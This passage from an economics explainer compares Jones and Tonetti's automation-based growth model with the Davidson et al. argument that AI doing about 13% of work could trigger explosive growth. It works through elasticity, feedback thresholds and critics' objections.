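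The fall in computers' share suggests that σ is below 1 but does not show how far below. If σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing a fixed set of tasks, a tenfold rise in their output relative to the rest of the economy would have cut their share about 200-fold. Their share fell by less than a third, so either computers took over enough new tasks to offset most of the predicted fall, or σ is closer to 1 than Jones assumes. The figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the spending on AI data centres.

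Scarce inputs have gained value during the data centre boom. Carollo and colleagues found that prices have risen in industries that directly supply data centres, such as memory chips.

### How Jones and Tonetti measured automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the history of automation to estimate how quickly AI might change growth. In the model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and a company uses whichever is cheaper. Both cost the same at the moment a company switches, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people do.

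They divide growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and equipment do not explain, as follows:

productivity growth = people's improvement + other causes + machines' share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

Productivity in American private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and received 35% of income, which accounts for all of that growth. People's improvement and other causes together contributed at most −0.1 points a year. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth since then would not have happened, even if existing machines had still improved as they did.

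To get these results, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No statistical agency records that, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report, to estimate it. The tool listed 100 or more essential tasks in each industry, such as engine assembly in car making, then estimated how far companies had automated each one in different years. For private business, the estimated average rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

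The conclusions depend heavily on that estimate. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. ChatGPT's instructions for the car industry included considering what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the questions about agriculture. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT "the key 'weak link' in our results so far" and said they planned to improve it.

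Jones and Tonetti usually set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. A review of many studies found an average elasticity of 0.3 between labour and equipment, while two recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all these estimates as upper limits on σ, because companies can replace workers with equipment partly by automating new tasks, which makes labour and equipment look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

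### What their simulations predict

The forecasting part of the model adds a feedback loop. Research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. This raises output, part of which funds more research. Machines can also take over research tasks.

| Version in 2026 | Income above trend in 2040 | Income above trend in 2060 | Growth in 2040 in the faster scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
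| January draft | 4% | 19% | – |
| March draft | 3% | 13% | Nearly 10% a year |
| May slides | 4% | 15% | 13% a year |

The simulations in Jones and Tonetti's paper start in 2020, and trend growth is about 2% a year. In the January draft, growth eventually reached at least 5% a year in every scenario, but only after many decades. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the latest version on November 23, 2026.

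The March draft added the faster scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Jones called it "Moore's Law everywhere" in his May slides, after the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Income in 2040 is about three times its trend level in this scenario. But the scenario already has growth above 4% in 2020, and actual growth that year was not that high. If the faster improvement began now, its results would arrive several years later than in the simulation.

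What happens after that depends on whether people always have to do some tasks. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a February talk, reports that if machines eventually do everything, simulated income becomes infinite before 2060 in the faster scenario and in about two centuries in the slower one. Infinite income is a sign that the model has left something out, such as limited energy, rather than a forecast. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower scenario, the two paths look almost the same for the next 75 years.

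Part of the slower scenario's acceleration has little to do with AI. To match past data, the model includes an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percentage points a year, which Jones and Tonetti assume gradually disappears. Growth in the March draft rises by only half a percentage point by 2075, so the fading drag could account for much of the increase.

### When growth explodes in their model

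Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on a number they call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself. With the values in the March draft,

Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × s ÷ (1 − s)),

where s is machines' long-run share of income. The one third means that 1% more research effort eventually produces about a third of a percent more ideas. Each 1% more ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better. The effect on machines grows with their share of income, and the division by 1 − s reflects the extra output that goes into building more machines.

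If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. With s at 36%, Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the slower scenario, so growth settles at a very high steady rate of 19% a year after a very long time. In the faster scenario, the 4.13 becomes 9.96, and Φ is about 2.

The slower scenario is so close to the threshold that a small change in the inputs puts it on the other side. The March draft calculates s from σ and from μ, a measure of how quickly tasks become harder for machines:

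s = 1 ÷ (μ × (1 − σ)).

With the draft's values of μ = 3.46 and σ = 0.3, the result is 41%, not 36%, and Φ is about 1.13. With σ = 0.2 the result is 36%, so the draft seems to mix two sets of inputs.

Crossing the threshold would not necessarily make growth fast. A simplified version of the model gives the time until income becomes infinite as

years = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × present growth rate).

At 2% growth and a Φ of 1.13, that is nearly 400 years. In the faster scenario, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation gives about 40 because the last weak links take a long time to disappear.

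### How 13% automation could be enough

Tom Davidson, one of the economists behind the "industrial explosion" idea, reached a more dramatic result with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Their paper first circulated in 2025 as *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, and a newer version appeared in May 2026. Their model has separate technologies, with advances in one contributing to advances in others, whereas Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy.

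In the technological loop, better AI software gets more research out of the same chips, and that research can improve both software and chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and a richer economy can afford more chips and research. Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against both loops. Growth explodes if an improvement leads, through all the loops together, to a further improvement larger than the first.

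In their calibration, this happens if AI does 13% of the work in every sector. A simplified calculation with round numbers shows how so small a share could be enough. Define effective computing as the number of chips, multiplied by the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Now suppose that research effort everywhere, and the work that goes into making goods, all rise by 1%. Effective computing eventually rises through four channels:

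| Channel | Gain in effective computing |
|---|---|
| More efficient AI software | 1% |
| Better chips | 5% |
| More chips, because the extra work raises output | 1% |
| More chips, because better general technology raises output | 0.5% |
| Total | 7.5% |

The figure for software reflects the finding that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have grown at about the same rate. For chips, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that the number of transistors on a chip had grown about 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, a ratio of five. For general technology, Jones and Tonetti's value of one third rises to one half once the extra output also pays for more equipment.

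If AI does a share a of all this work, 1% more effective computing adds a% to research and production. That in turn adds 7.5 × a% to effective computing. The loop reinforces itself if

7.5 × a > 1,

so a must be above 13.3%.

Better chips account for two thirds of the total. Without them the sum is 2.5, and AI would have to do 40% of the work. If research improved chips half as much as it did in the past, AI would have to do 20%. Even fully automating research on AI software alone would only bring the sum to 1, right at the threshold, before allowing for any shortage of computing for experiments.

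The estimate for chips is also the one that physical delays would affect most. It covers decades in which research effort grew slowly enough for companies to build new factories and machines. If AI increased that effort tenfold in a year, researchers would still have to wait for new production equipment, and the gain would probably be less than five to one for some time. The calculation includes no minimum time for experiments or construction, so it can show that growth would accelerate but not how soon.

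### The race between weak links and automation

The 13% threshold assumes that AI's share of the work stays the same as its output grows. That holds if σ is 1, but if σ is lower, AI's output becomes so cheap that its share of total costs shrinks, which weakens the loops. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider two opposing effects. Bottlenecks reduce the importance of tasks that AI already does, while further automation gives it new ones. Growth can explode if automation is fast enough to outweigh the bottlenecks.

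In the simplest form of Jones and Tonetti's model, where all tasks are alike, machines keep a constant share of costs if

growth of (machine tasks ÷ human tasks) = (1 − σ) × growth of (machines' capacity ÷ people's capacity).

Suppose AI does 13% of tasks and accounts for 13% of costs. To keep that share of costs while its capacity grows, it would have to do this share of tasks:

| Growth in AI's capacity relative to people's | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
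|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 10-fold | 16% | 32% | 43% |
| 100-fold | 19% | 60% | 79% |
| 1,000-fold | 23% | 83% | 95% |

AI has to take over almost nothing new if σ is close to 1, but almost the whole economy if σ is 0.3. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, so AI's capacity could grow tenfold in about 14 months. At σ = 0.3, AI's share of tasks would have to rise from 13% to 43% in that time to keep up with the growth in capacity. American business took more than 30 years to make a comparable change in Jones and Tonetti's data.

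If AI takes on new tasks too slowly for a few years to keep its share of costs from falling, growth could still accelerate again later. As that share fell, so would the gain from making AI even cheaper. But the enormous spare capacity would remain available, so each further task that AI learned to do would become cheap almost immediately.

Jones and Tonetti's model contains the same race. In their baseline, the two sides stay roughly even, and machines' share of income holds steady at around 36%. By their formula, growth explodes if that share is above 38% in the slower scenario or 20% in the faster one. The 20% threshold is not far from Davidson and colleagues' 13%, although Jones and Tonetti's share counts all machines, not just AI. Once machines everywhere improve as computers did, the two models give largely the same result, which is that growth can explode.

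### Whether the past is a guide

Jones and Tonetti say that earlier work on explosive growth, including Davidson and colleagues' paper, shows what is possible in theory, whereas they use industry data to estimate how large the effects will be. Critics object to the use of these data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in their model is specific to AI. The model describes how automation worked over the past several decades, but some of the numbers it treats as fixed may change when machines can do research.

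The one third in the formula for Φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones, and it could rise if AI made earlier research easier to find and combine. If it rose to one half, Φ in the slower scenario would go from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode. Jones and Tonetti's value of one third comes from a long period in which research became steadily harder. It is too early to tell whether AI has changed that trend outside mathematics. In mathematics, there have been a few months of rapid results, but these may partly reflect a backlog of problems that suited the models.

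Coey also objected that the model spreads innovation evenly across tasks, when inventors have the most to gain from improving whatever is holding everyone else back. But they had the same incentive in the past, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. The objection works only if AI makes it easier to direct research at a chosen bottleneck or makes that research more productive.

Coey also suggested adding digital workers, which companies could create far faster than people can raise and train children. The existing model already allows machines to do a person's whole task, so the effect of adding these workers depends on how many tasks they can do and how fast their number grows. Coey accepted that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Eighteen days after his post, the March draft added the computer-industry scenario, which addresses some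 of his concerns about speed but still has no separate loop for AI improving itself.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, whereas he reads Jones's slower scenario as putting that in the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of their disagreement. He also argues that σ hardly matters once human labour is no longer one of the weak links.

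That is partly right. If machines can do every necessary task, growth no longer depends on slow human improvement. Binder estimates that an automated economy could double every year or two, which would allow growth well above 30%. But σ would still determine how badly a shortage of energy or chip-making equipment held back everything else. McCluskey accepts that there will be such limits.

His argument is weaker on the date. He extrapolates from AI models' rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical work, and thinks robots now need mainly more data, more computing and ordinary hardware engineering. Figure's robots still failed at 44% of household tasks in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Such jobs require dexterity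 in unfamiliar surroundings, which robots handle worst. But forecasters placed famous mathematical proofs decades away shortly before AI produced them, so a confident prediction of several decades is also hard to defend.

At a talk in Berkeley, Jones conceded that technologists had been right about AI's progress over the last few years, according to the newsletter Future Economist, but he thought they might still overlook obstacles to using it widely. In an article translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he expects growth to rise significantly, possibly above 5% a year, if AI removes almost all the weak links. According to a note in the translation, he took leave from Stanford to become a paid employee of Anthropic from June 30, 2026, and the company approached him after he had finished the article.

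Other economists who expect rapid progress in AI also doubt that growth will explode soon. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) calls growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years and suggests 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. It contrasts this with Amodei's suggestion of 10% to 15% and a forecast of 30% or more by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Growth at that baseline would still be much faster than in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, which puts income in 2040 4% above trend. If American growth rose from 2% to 4.5% a year in 2027 and stayed there, income in 2040 would be about 37% above trend.

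Harm from AI could come sooner than these gains. Jones points out that machines have to strengthen nearly every link before the economy benefits fully, while an attacker can do damage by breaking just one. Someone who used a highly capable AI to hack the financial system could reduce output long before AI had automated enough tasks to raise growth much.

The share of income that goes to computing could show whether automation is keeping pace with falling prices. If AI gets cheaper but takes over few new tasks, that share should eventually fall, as it did after 2000. If AI takes over new tasks fast enough, the share should rise even while prices collapse. Labour receives around two thirds of all income, so AI doing 13% of today's human work would correspond to about 9% of income. About 3% now goes to computers of every kind. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised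 revenue in July 2026, less than 0.1% of world output. That revenue is growing very fast, but investment booms can also raise it for a time, so computing's share of income would have to keep rising for several years to be good evidence of an approaching growth explosion.
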